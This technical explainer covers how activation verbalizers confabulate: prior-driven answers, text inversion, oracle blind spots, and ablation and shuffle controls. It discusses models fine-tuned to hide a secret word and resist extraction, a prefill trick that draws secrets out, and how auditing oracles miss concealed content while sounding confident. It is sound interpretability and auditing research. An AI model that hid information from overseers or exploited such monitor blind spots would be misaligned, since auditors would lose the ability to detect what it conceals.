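# Confabulation in activation verbalizers: when a description of a model's internal state comes from somewhere else

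## What is an activation verbalizer, and when does it confabulate?

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in the internal numbers of another language model, the target model, and produces plain-language text about them. Researchers build verbalizers because the target's internal state consists of long lists of unlabelled numbers, which are otherwise close to unreadable. A user can ask a verbalizer which word the target is about to write, or whether it has identified its input as a test, and get a written answer.

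A verbalizer has a language model's general knowledge and fluency, so it can produce a convincing description without using the target model's activations at all. Confabulation is plausible content in its output that those activations do not support. Some of that content is correct, which makes confabulation hard to detect.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes the result. Each step adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token.

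After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. An activation from an intermediate layer can therefore hold information about both text the model has already processed and text it has yet to write.

Verbalizers are designed to produce whole sentences, while older tools for interpreting activations give more limited output. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, and it can only sort them into categories fixed in advance. The logit lens converts an activation directly into next-token probabilities, which yields single words.

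### Three families of verbalizer

The simplest family needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave the general recipe. A researcher runs the target on some text and copies out one activation, then starts a second run on a different prompt that contains a placeholder such as "x". When the second run reaches a chosen layer, the copied activation replaces the vector at the placeholder, and the model writes on from there. The model in the second run may be the target itself or a larger relative. (The paper's own phrase "target model" refers to the model that does the describing, the reverse of later usage.)

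The output depends heavily on the prompt. "The largest city in x" calls for one fact, while a list of names with short descriptions, ending in "x", calls for another description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the second kind of prompt with the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna, patching in activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With activations from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, evidently Wales. With the activation from layer 6, it named Diana and gave her dates.

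In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) prompted LLaMA-2-70B-Chat with five placeholder tokens and asked it to summarise the "message" they contained. They inserted the same activation at all five placeholders at layer 3, whatever layer it had come from. They hypothesised that the residual additions give all layers a shared format, so the model can interpret a vector from one layer at another.

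That seems to be only partly true, because an untrained model has never processed a mid-layer activation in a position that normally holds an ordinary word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents fine-tuning as the remedy, and fine-tuning defines the family of trained question-answerers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of the target model on activations paired with questions and answers. Their method copies the layer 15 activations of every token in a passage, inserts them at the bottom of the verbalizer's stack of layers and adds a question, which the verbalizer then answers.

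Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models of this kind on a broader mix of tasks, with the aim that they should handle any question. An oracle's prompt contains the number of the source layer, a row of "?" tokens as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, each activation h enters its placeholder by addition:

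u′ = u + ‖u‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here u is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales h to the length of u without changing its direction, so that activations from any layer have comparable strength. Karvonen and colleagues chose to add the rescaled vector to u rather than replace u with it, because replacement made the activations grow too large during training. The placeholders can take one activation, many, or the difference between the activations of two versions of a model.

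Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give the verbalizer a fixed instruction instead of a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt every time, which told the verbalizer to describe a vector. They multiplied the activation by a constant and substituted it for the embedding of one special token in that prompt (the vector that represents the token at the model's input). The verbalizer then wrote four or five short snippets of text, under 500 tokens in all, from which a second model, the reconstructor, had to recover the activation. Without further training, a copy of the target model produced nonsense as a verbalizer, so they first trained it on summaries of the source texts.

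### What an answer can draw on

All three families fit one description. A verbalizer defines a probability distribution

p(y | q, h)

over possible texts y, given a question or instruction q and an activation h. For an NLA, q never changes. The hope is that y varies with h because it reports something about the target's internal state. Three other things can produce a good-looking y.

One is the verbalizer's prior, the distribution of answers it would give if the activation provided no information. The prior reflects all the facts and habits the verbalizer picked up in training, and it can score well by itself on a test with few possible answers. Chen and colleagues, for instance, had SelfIE choose between two possible states of an object in a text-based game. It chose correctly roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the layer, but random guessing would be correct 50 percent of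 the time.

Another route is text inversion, in which the verbalizer recovers the target's input text from the activation and answers from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) gives the example of a target that has processed a passage about someone called Alice. When asked for Alice's country of origin, a verbalizer might report what the target has stored about her, or it might recover only her name and fill in the country from its own memory. In the second case, the answer comes from text inversion combined with the prior, and it doesn't show what the target knows.

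Li and colleagues want verbalizers to provide privileged information, meaning information that can be obtained from the target's internal state but not from its input or by prompting it. Whether information counts as privileged depends partly on how hard investigators try to get it by prompting. For example, some models that refuse to reveal a secret will reveal it if an investigator starts a sentence with "The secret is" and lets them finish it.

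The wording of q can also supply the answer. Formally, this effect is part of the prior, which already depends on the question, but it deserves separate attention because the investigator controls the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of asking an oracle whether the target represents a user as Russian, which itself makes "yes" a reasonable guess. A question that asks for a reason also tends to elicit one. In one of their tests, an oracle was asked to explain the assistant's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and it gave an unrelated theory about how memorable a brand name was. An NLA receives no such cue, but it can still draw on its prior and on text inversion.

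### Correct answers that ignore the activation

Whether an answer is correct and whether it depends on the activation are separate matters, and the combinations give four cases.

| | Depends on the activation | Does not depend on the activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | An oracle names the secret word that a model hints at but never states. | After "Mount Everest", a verbalizer adds "is a popular tourist attraction". |
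| **False** | An NLA asserts that a text on Korean historical records names a particular source, which it does not. | An oracle gives the same stock word, "moon", for every model, including one whose secret word is "gold". |

In the secret-word case, Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 models, each fine-tuned to guide a user towards a different word, as in the party game Taboo. The word did not appear in the prompts that supplied the activations. The oracle named it 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. An oracle that ignored the activations would give the same spread of answers for all 20 models, so if it named one word per answer, it would be right at most 5 percent of the time on average. Although nearly four in five of the oracle's answers were wrong, most of the correct ones must therefore have depended on the activations.

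The dangerous answers are those in the top-right cell, which are correct but ungrounded because they ignore the activation. In the Everest example that Chen and colleagues use to explain the problem, the activation may contain only the mountain's name, and the rest of the description follows from the words already written. The description is true, but a reader would be mistaken to take it as a finding about the target. Similarly, in the constructed example of the stock word, the oracle that always gives "moon" is right about the "moon" model and wrong about the "gold" model, but has learned nothing about either. Real oracles have some of this tendency. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often answer even when their confidence is low.

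A lenient scoring rule can count lucky guesses as information read from an activation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on facts about invented people, shuffling their favourite sports and board games so that a name gave no hint of the answer. Patchscopes appeared to recover the sport in 24 percent of cases and the game in 27 percent, compared with 3 and 0 percent for a model given only the text. But Patchscopes is usually scored by inserting the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counting a success if any of the outputs contains the answer. Li and colleagues attribute the scores to lucky hits over many tries, since there are only so many well-known sports and board games.

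Chen and colleagues proposed a way to measure dependence word by word. Their relevancy score is the probability of a word with the activation in place, minus its probability without the activation, with the preceding words held fixed:

score(yᵢ) = p(yᵢ | q, y before i, h) − p(yᵢ | q, y before i)

The difference should be close to zero for "tourist attraction", because those words are likely either way. Grounding should therefore be judged separately for each claim, because one sentence can begin with a grounded name and end with ungrounded detail.

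However, an answer can score high and fall in the top-left cell without containing any privileged information. Text inversion also depends on the activation, because the verbalizer recovers the text from it.

False answers can depend on the activation too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLA's description of one passage included a reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The passage was about Korean historical records but did not mention that source. The NLA's instruction is the same for every activation, so the Korean theme could only have come from the activation. The theme is grounded, but the specific citation looks like confabulation, at least when judged against the text.

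### True of the text, encoded, or used

Papers use three different standards to judge whether a verbalizer's claim is correct. The claim can be true of the source text, which anyone can check by reading it. It can describe information encoded in the activation vector. Or it can describe information the target model uses, meaning that the information affects what the model does next.

A claim can be true of the text without being encoded in the activations. For example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues' prompt was about Diana, but descriptions of the activations from layers 1 and 2 mentioned only Wales.

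A claim can also be false about the text but true of the activation. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They applied the NLA to the line break between the two, before the model had written any of the second line. The explanation included the phrase "Final token 'rabbit' followed by newline". The last word was actually "it", and no rabbit had appeared in the text, but the phrase is probably right about the activation because the model seems to have prepared the rhyme in advance. A grader checking claims against the text would count this phrase, the most informative part of the explanation, as a confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their confabulation figures cover only claims about the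 input, not claims about the model's thinking.

The verbalizer's "rabbit" description is probably right, but it is hard to establish that the activation encoded the word. A verbalizer that recovered only "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation could come up with "rabbit" by itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the layers above the insertion point can add information the activation never held. Suppose an activation from "United States" is inserted at x in the prompt "The largest city in x", and the output is New York City. The activation may have held the city, or it may have held only the country and the verbalizer supplied the city. The method shows only that the answer can be decoded with the verbalizer's help. The rabbit case has some independent support, since earlier work with other methods found Claude Haiku 3.5 planning the same rhyme at the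 same point.

Showing that the target uses the information requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the NLA's explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the target's activation at the line break. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed Haiku 3.5's at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a vector built from text that mentions mice may simply make a model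 more likely to write "mouse", so they ran a second experiment in which the edit did not name the outcome. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

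## Why would training leave a verbalizer relying on its prior?

A verbalizer learns to read activations only to the extent that its training rewards reading them. Developers train activation oracles much as they train other language models. They supply an activation h, a question q and a reference answer y, and adjust the verbalizer's weights to make y more probable. The loss on each example is −ln p(y | q, h), which is near zero when the verbalizer gives y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. NLAs start with a similar stage, but their main training rewards reconstruction instead.

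The loss depends only on the probability of the reference answer. A verbalizer can raise that probability by reading the activation or by learning which answers usually follow which questions.

### How much reading can reduce the loss

Suppose a verbalizer ignores h altogether. The best it can do is to match the frequency of each answer to each question in the training data. Its average loss is then the conditional entropy H(y | q), which measures how uncertain the answer is for someone who has only the question. A verbalizer that extracts everything relevant from the activation can get its loss down to H(y | q, h), the uncertainty that remains for someone who has both. The difference between the two is the mutual information between answer and activation, given the question:

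I(y; h | q) = H(y | q) − H(y | q, h)

Reading can't reduce the average loss by more than this.

For a yes/no question the reduction is small. If "no" is the right answer in 90 percent of the training examples, then

H(y | q) = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats

If a yes-or-no question has the same answer 90% of the time, reading the activation perfectly gains an average of only 0.325 nats over relying on the prior, even when the activation settles the answer completely (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). With an even split between "yes" and "no", the limit rises to ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, because the prior alone is then no better than a coin toss.

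In longer answers, reading the activation helps a verbalizer predict only a few words. For example, a verbalizer that has seen the format a few times can predict the first four words of "The secret word is leaf" without an activation, and needs the activation only for "leaf". The first four words still count towards the loss, so the verbalizer can reduce its loss without reading the activation.

A verbalizer may still learn to use its activations. Enough training should achieve even a gain of 0.325 nats if the activations contain the information and the verbalizer can learn to extract it. But a verbalizer starts out as a language model, so it already has most of what it needs for a good prior, while it still has to learn how to interpret inserted vectors.

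A lopsided prior also affects verbalizers that do read the activation. Suppose an activation contains moderate evidence for "yes", which is four times as likely to appear when "yes" is correct as when "no" is. With a 90/10 prior in favour of "no", this evidence raises the odds of "yes" from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. The verbalizer's most likely answer is still "no", even though it has read the activation perfectly. With an even prior, the same evidence would raise the probability of "yes" to 80 percent.

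### Why it guesses when it can't read

If no reference answer in the training data is "I don't know", putting any probability on those words raises a verbalizer's loss. Putting 10 percent there would add −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, to the loss on every example, so training pushes that probability towards zero.

When such a verbalizer is given an activation it can't interpret, its best option under the loss is to rely on its prior. Its probabilities may well reflect the uncertainty, with 90 percent on one answer and 10 percent on the other. But a user normally sees only one piece of text, usually the likeliest, and can't tell from it whether a "no" came from the prior or the activation. This is consistent with the finding that Karvonen and colleagues' oracles tend to answer even when their confidence is low.

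### What activation oracles practise

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting neighbouring text | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before, or just after, these activations? |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this a negative review? |
| Questions about a system prompt (an assistant's standing instructions) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

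In the neighbouring-text task, the question gives almost no clue to the answer. An oracle that ignores the activation can do little more than produce typical prose, so training on this task strongly favours reading the activation. The passages come half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations, and the text to be predicted never overlaps with the tokens that supplied the activations. But the task trains the oracle to recover text, and after doing so 600,000 times, it can easily default to text inversion on other questions too.

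Karvonen and colleagues took some precautions against this in the yes/no task. They noted that the oracle can answer many of these questions by text inversion when it receives activations from a whole passage, so they gave it just one activation in two-thirds of the examples. They took that activation from a random position up to five tokens before the end, because the oracle generalised poorly when the position was fixed.

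They also kept the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers roughly equal within each task, so reading can gain at most about 0.693 nats. But a balanced task can still contain questions for which one answer is much more common. For most of the source datasets, they made the "no" examples by swapping the correct label for a random wrong one. For example, a set of texts might have 100 possible place names, with London correct for 10 percent of the texts and each wrong name equally likely to be chosen. The answer to a question about London would then be "yes" 92 percent of the time, and reading would gain at most 0.29 nats on it.

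The system-prompt questions from Pan and colleagues' dataset have conversational answers, and the oracle learned their style. In a test that asked for a hidden instruction word for word, it often replied in chatty sentences when the scoring required a phrase of three to five words. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the training answers, and used GPT-4.1 to extract the phrase before scoring. The wording of an oracle's answer, including how confident it sounds, can therefore come from its training data while the content comes from the activation.

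### When text recovery overrides the question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a case in which the text-recovery habit took over completely. They trained oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 in two stages. In the first, the model received an activation and had to reproduce up to 50 of the preceding tokens. This stage used between 16,000 and 3 million sequences, depending on the oracle. In the second, the model learned to answer questions, using Pan and colleagues' data.

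On most evaluations, these oracles did about as well as oracles that started from an NLA. But on CoT Hints, the oracles trained on 2 and 3 million sequences of text recovery attempted to reproduce the preceding tokens instead of answering the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the question-answering stage had failed to override the behavior learned from text recovery.

The information argument offers an explanation if the roles of question and activation are reversed. The task never changes during the first stage, so the prompt carries no information about which answer is right, and attending to a question does not lower the loss. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, mixed text recovery with other tasks, so their oracles had to use the question to identify the task. This failure also differs from answering out of the prior, because the oracles that failed probably did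 read the activation, but their output was unrelated to the user's question.

### Oracles that miss the word they trained around

An activation can also contain information that no training answer requires. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested what happens to an oracle's ability to report that information.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. "Cooperative" models gave clues without saying the word, while "strict" models also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. They trained some models only on Taboo data and others on an even mix of Taboo data and ordinary chat, for a total of 20 models.

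Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe and data, varying only the model that supplied the activations. The base oracle was trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. The others were each trained on activations from one of the Taboo models, which had a secret word but processed the same film reviews and web pages. In the test, every oracle received activations from a Taboo model's reply and the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

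An oracle might be expected to do best on the kind of model it had trained on, but it did worst. These are the results for cooperative models with pure Taboo training, as the share of answers that contained the exact word, averaged over the five words:

| Prompt to the Taboo model | Base oracle | Oracle from a model with another word | Oracle from a model with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
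| Tells it to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Tries to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Asks for a hint, but the reply is a fixed neutral phrase | 68% | 4% | under 1% |

Bersia and Gaintseva present the top row as an average over all prompt types, but the row matches their detailed results only for hint requests. On unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic, no oracle named the word.

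The table shows a broad decline from training on any Taboo model and a further loss specific to a particular word. On hint requests, the verbalizer lost 23 percentage points from training on any Taboo model and another 36 from training on one with the same word. With neutral replies, nearly all of the loss came from training on a Taboo model, whatever its word.

It was also much weaker in the other groups. When half of the Taboo model's training data was ordinary chat, same-word oracles named the word in 66 percent of hint replies, compared with 73 percent for other-word oracles. For strict models trained only on Taboo data, the figures were 37 and 39 percent.

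A model with two secret words, leaf and moon, gives a cleaner comparison, because every oracle receives the same activations. On hint replies, the base oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The oracle from the leaf model gave 0.011 and 0.239, so it lost most of its ability to name "leaf" and about a quarter of its ability to name "moon". The oracle from the moon model gave 0.069 and 0.143, a loss on "moon" alone. (Bersia and Gaintseva write that the moon oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf". Their numbers show the reverse, and the blind spot appears only in comparison with the base oracle.)

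### Where the word gets lost

The base oracle's success shows that the word could be recovered from the Taboo models' activations. A same-word oracle might fail to detect the word, or detect it but fail to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva argue for the second explanation, citing three kinds of evidence.

They first trained probes on the oracles' own internal states. On hint replies, a probe near the output, at layer 33 of 36, identified which of the five words the Taboo model had been hiding with about 93 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 20 percent. Accuracy was about the same for same-word oracles and the base oracle.

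This is weaker evidence than it looks. The probes used the oracle's states averaged over the text of its answer. If an oracle consistently answered "tree" for the leaf model, a probe could identify the leaf model from "tree" alone. The probes were also about 98 percent accurate at layer 4, but according to the paper's appendix, the activations entered the oracle at layer 18. If that is right, the probes at layer 4 could have picked up only indirect traces, such as the words the oracle had already written.

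The second test applied the logit lens to the oracles and ranked the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary by probability. On hint replies from the cooperative leaf model, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 in the base oracle and 8,788 in the oracle from the leaf model. The other four words fell from first or second to between 97th and 267th. The gap between the two kinds of oracle was small in the early layers and grew sharply in the later ones, as expected if the word is lost before it reaches the output.

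Oracle training leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small update to each layer. In the third test, Bersia and Gaintseva removed these updates from six layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The probability came close to the base oracle's level for "flag" and "moon", and reached roughly half that level for the other three words. Removing the updates from the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, and removing them from the last six had little effect.

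This is the best of the three pieces of evidence because removing an update can't add information about the word. The oracle must already have had access to that information, unless the removal made these common nouns more likely in general. But each oracle was tested only on the model it was trained on, with 20 replies per word, so the result doesn't show whether the removal recovered one suppressed word or made the oracle better at reading activations in general.

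The failing oracles were often confident, so an auditor who treated low uncertainty as a sign of reliability would have been misled. On hint replies from the leaf model, the oracle from that model gave its most likely token an average probability of 0.86, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. On prompts that tried to extract the word from a strict model, the same-word oracles almost never named it, yet their uncertainty averaged only 0.2 nats, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. The base oracle did no better on those prompts, but its uncertainty was 5.7 nats.

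### Does the information argument predict the blind spot?

Bersia and Gaintseva attribute their result to a learned reporting policy. In their account, an oracle trained on a Taboo model's activations still represents the secret word, but training changes how its middle layers pass the word on to the output. They don't claim to have found the exact computation or to know why training produces it.

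The information argument predicts part of the result, namely that an oracle trained on the leaf model's activations won't specialize in "leaf". None of its training questions has an answer that depends on the secret word. The word is the same throughout training, so it has no mutual information with the answers, and the loss doesn't reward reporting it.

The absence of reward explains why these oracles didn't improve, but not why they got worse. To explain that, we must also assume that the constant trace of "leaf" would otherwise leak into the oracle's answers. If an oracle tends to verbalize whatever is in an activation, "leaf" will sometimes become more probable in answers about film reviews, where it is wrong. The loss then penalises the leak, and the oracle learns to discount that part of the activation.

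Some of Bersia and Gaintseva's other measurements fit this account. On unrelated prompts, they subtracted the original model's average activation from each Taboo model's and applied the logit lens to the difference. For cooperative models with pure Taboo training, where the blind spot was strongest, "moon", "wave" and "leaf" ranked between about 350 and 730 in the vocabulary, so these models carried a trace of the word even when it was irrelevant. When half the training data was ordinary chat, all five words ranked below 20,000 and the blind spot was mild. The exception is "book", which left no trace under pure Taboo training (rank about 47,000) but still had a clear blind spot.

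A simpler explanation is that the oracle inherited its blind spot from the Taboo model, which had already learned never to say "leaf". The paper is inconsistent about whether this was possible. One passage calls an oracle a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads, but the more detailed appendix describes every oracle as an addition to the original Qwen3-8B, with only the training activations differing. If the appendix is right, the blind spot must have come from the activations. Training two oracles on the same activations, one from the original weights and one from the Taboo model's, would show how much the starting weights and the activations each contribute.

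### How much an oracle's silence is worth

When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, how strongly that suggests the concept is absent depends on how often the oracle names it when it is present. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is hiding a certain concept, and that the oracle never names the concept when it is absent. If the oracle names it 94 percent of the time when it is present, as the base oracle does on hint replies, silence should lower the auditor's estimate to about 6 percent. If the oracle names it 35 percent of the time, silence should lower the estimate only to about 39 percent.

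In a real audit, nobody knows the detection rate because nobody knows what the model is hiding. An oracle that misses the secret word is also unlikely to return nothing. If it has a blind spot for "leaf", it still names a different word, and an auditor may investigate that instead.

The choice of training activations therefore matters. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models and applied them to fine-tuned versions, like the base oracle here. An auditor who has only the suspect model, and trains an oracle on its activations, would have the equivalent of the same-word oracle. It is uncertain how serious that would be outside this experiment, because Bersia and Gaintseva used one base model and five artificial secrets, and the effect shrank when the Taboo models' training included ordinary chat.

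## What do ablated and shuffled activations show?

A verbalizer's test score reflects both what it read from the activations and what it would have answered without them. To separate the two, a researcher can replace the activation, ask the same question again and score the new answer against the same reference. If accuracy stays the same, the verbalizer didn't need the original activation to reach that score. If accuracy falls, the reason depends on the replacement, because some replacements do more than remove information.

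### Removing the activation or replacing it with an artificial one

In the simplest control, the researcher leaves the placeholder tokens in the prompt but injects no activation. The verbalizer's score then estimates how well it can answer from its prior, including any help from the wording of the question. But every example in an oracle's training came with an activation, so an empty placeholder is unfamiliar. The oracle may refuse to answer or revert to the behavior of the chat model it started from, and either would change its score for reasons unrelated to whether it can read activations. In an untrained method such as Patchscopes, the placeholder isn't empty without an injection, because the model processes the letter "x".

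For some verbalizers, injecting a zero vector is the same control as injecting nothing. The injection formula of Karvonen and colleagues divides each activation by its length, which is impossible for a zero vector. If the code avoids the error with a tiny constant in the denominator, it adds nothing to the placeholder, so the run is identical to one with no activation. In an NLA, the scaled activation replaces a token's embedding. A zero vector therefore erases the embedding, while skipping the injection leaves it intact, so the two runs may give different answers.

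An average vector is the mean of many activations from the same layer and the same kind of position. Averaging should keep what the activations have in common and cancel out their differences, so the verbalizer's output on this vector estimates its answer to a typical input.

However, the average activation still contains information. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't apply the logit lens to raw activations because the structure shared by all assistant replies dominated them, and averaging preserves that structure. If every text in a test is a film review and most are positive, the average may still convey both facts. This can raise the control's score and make the verbalizer seem to read less from the activations than it does. Averaging also shortens the vector, because the parts that differ cancel out. If a formula then rescales every vector to a fixed length, the shared part enters the verbalizer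 more strongly than it would in a real activation.

A norm-matched random vector has a random direction and the length of a real activation. It tests whether any disturbance at the placeholder would produce the same answer. But a random vector is very different from an uninformative activation. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any particular direction is typically only about 0.016, so it resembles almost nothing the verbalizer was trained on, and the output may be gibberish.

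Replacing real activations with random vectors can exaggerate how much the verbalizer depends on the real ones. Suppose a verbalizer answers "yes" whatever real activation it is given, and is right 80 percent of the time. If random vectors turn a quarter of its answers into nonsense, its score drops to 60 percent, and the 20-point difference looks like evidence that it reads activations when it doesn't. Counting unusable answers separately would expose the problem. A gentler control uses random vectors with the same average and covariance (how the dimensions vary together) as real activations, which keeps them closer to what the verbalizer was trained on.

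### Swapping activations between examples

Shuffling largely avoids the problem of strange inputs, because every replacement is a real activation. The researcher gives the verbalizer the activation of another example from the same test and keeps the question and the reference answer fixed. The shuffle gap is the accuracy with the true activations minus the accuracy with the permuted ones:

gap = (1/n) Σᵢ [ŷ(qᵢ, hᵢ) = yᵢ] − (1/n) Σᵢ [ŷ(qᵢ, h_π(i)) = yᵢ]

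Here n is the number of examples, ŷ is the verbalizer's answer, and π is the permutation that determines which example's activation is used. Each bracket equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Averaging the second term over many permutations reduces the effect of any single shuffle.

The activation swapped in from another example should come from the same layer and the same kind of token position as the one it replaces. If each example supplies a row of activations, the whole row has to be swapped together, since a mixture of vectors from different texts would be another strange input.

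Shuffling the finished answers takes less computation than running the verbalizer again on shuffled activations, but the two are equivalent only if every example has the same question. Suppose a test asks "Is this text about London?" for some texts and "Is this text about sport?" for others, and the oracle tends to answer "no" to the London question and "yes" to the sport question. Shuffling the answers would also break the link between question and answer, so the gap would include any accuracy that came from this habit rather than from reading the activations.

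The gap between accuracy with real and shuffled activations is also limited, because a donated activation often comes from an example with the same right answer. Even a perfect reader therefore gets many questions right after the shuffle. If 80 percent of the answers are "yes", donor and recipient share an answer 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the gap can't exceed 32 points. With an even split it can reach 50 points, so gaps from tests with different proportions of "yes" answers aren't directly comparable.

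### A more accurate oracle that reads less

Suppose two oracles answer the same yes/no question about 200 texts, and the right answer is "yes" for 160 of them.

| | Oracle A | Oracle B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 196 | 140 |
| Correct on the 160 "yes" texts | 160 | 128 |
| Correct on the 40 "no" texts | 4 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 78% |
| Expected accuracy after shuffling | 78.8% | 62% |
| Shuffle gap | 3.2 points | 16 points |

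Because the question never changes, the expected accuracy after shuffling follows from the frequencies. Oracle A answers "yes" 98 percent of the time, and "yes" is right for 80 percent of the texts. It answers "no" 2 percent of the time, and "no" is right for 20 percent:

A: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.788

B: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.620

A scores 82 percent and B scores 78 percent, but answering "yes" for all 200 texts would score 80 percent. B's answers depend much more on the activation. It identifies 70 percent of the "no" texts, compared with 10 percent for A.

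Even so, A's gap is the largest possible for an oracle that answers "no" only four times, because all four of those answers were right. It may have got more information from its activations than its answers show. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in real oracles. Those based on Qwen models often default to "No" on yes/no questions. On the task of detecting sycophancy (bending an answer to suit the user) from a model's written reasoning, Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that the oracle scores "yes" higher on a random positive example than on a random negative one, so chance is also 0.5.

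An oracle that always answered "No" would have an accuracy gap of exactly zero between true and shuffled activations, even if it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that it read nothing from the activations. Comparing AUC with true and shuffled activations would detect the difference in probability, and Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for yes/no questions in general. For open questions, a researcher can compare the log-probability of the reference answer under the true activation and under a swapped one, which can show a change even if the oracle's top answer is still wrong.

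### Testing whether the gap is more than luck

Each question gets an answer under both conditions, so the test should compare the two answers to each question. After a single shuffle, McNemar's test does this using only the questions whose score changed. For oracle A, a typical shuffle would turn about seven right answers wrong and one wrong answer right. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen 7 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the oracle reads the activations.

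A permutation test makes better use of the data. The researcher repeats the shuffle thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled accuracy equals or beats the true accuracy. Oracle A's score can only recur if all four "no" answers land on "no" texts:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.0014

So A almost certainly reads something. For B the corresponding probability is below one in 100 million. These probabilities indicate whether each one reads anything, and the size of the gap indicates how much of what it reads reaches the answers, so a study needs to report both.

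To compare the two oracles, a researcher can resample the 200 texts with replacement, keeping both oracles' results for each text together, and recompute the difference between their gaps each time. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval around the observed difference of 12.8 points. If several questions concern the same passage, or several replies come from the same fine-tuned model, the researcher should shuffle and resample whole passages or models. Otherwise, 300 replies from one model would count as 300 independent observations.

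### Closely matched examples

A randomly chosen donor usually differs from the original example in topic, style and length. A verbalizer that recognises only the topic can therefore have a large shuffle gap and still invent every detail. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* by choosing donors as similar as possible to the original example.

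They studied NLAs and swapped the explanations instead of the activations. Either swap has the same effect, because an NLA's instruction never changes and so its explanation depends only on the activation. For each of 12 classification datasets, they paired texts with similar wording and wrote one question whose answer differs between the two texts. This gave 658 pairs. They illustrate the method with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question "Who lent the book?"

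A separate language model acts as the judge. It sees the question, two candidate answers and one explanation, but neither the text nor the activation, and gives the right answer y a probability p. The judge does this once with the matched explanation and once with the hard negative, which is the explanation of the other text in the pair. The hard-negative separation is the log of the ratio:

separation = ln [ p(y | matched) / p(y | hard negative) ]

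An explanation scores above zero if it correctly identifies the lender, but zero if it conveys only that someone lent a book, because that fits both texts equally well.

Lek and colleagues also ran the judge without any explanation, which lets them split the separation into two parts:

predictive gain = ln p(y | matched) − ln p(y | no explanation)

mismatch penalty = ln p(y | no explanation) − ln p(y | hard negative)

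The gain measures how much the matched explanation helps the judge, and the penalty measures how much the hard negative misleads it. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 without an explanation, 0.8 with the matched one and 0.2 with the hard negative. The gain is then 0.47 nats, the penalty 0.92 and the separation 1.39. Both explanations moved the judge by 30 percentage points, but the penalty is about twice the gain because the logarithm changes faster at low probabilities. Starting from 0.5, the gain can't exceed 0.69 nats, while the penalty has no upper limit.

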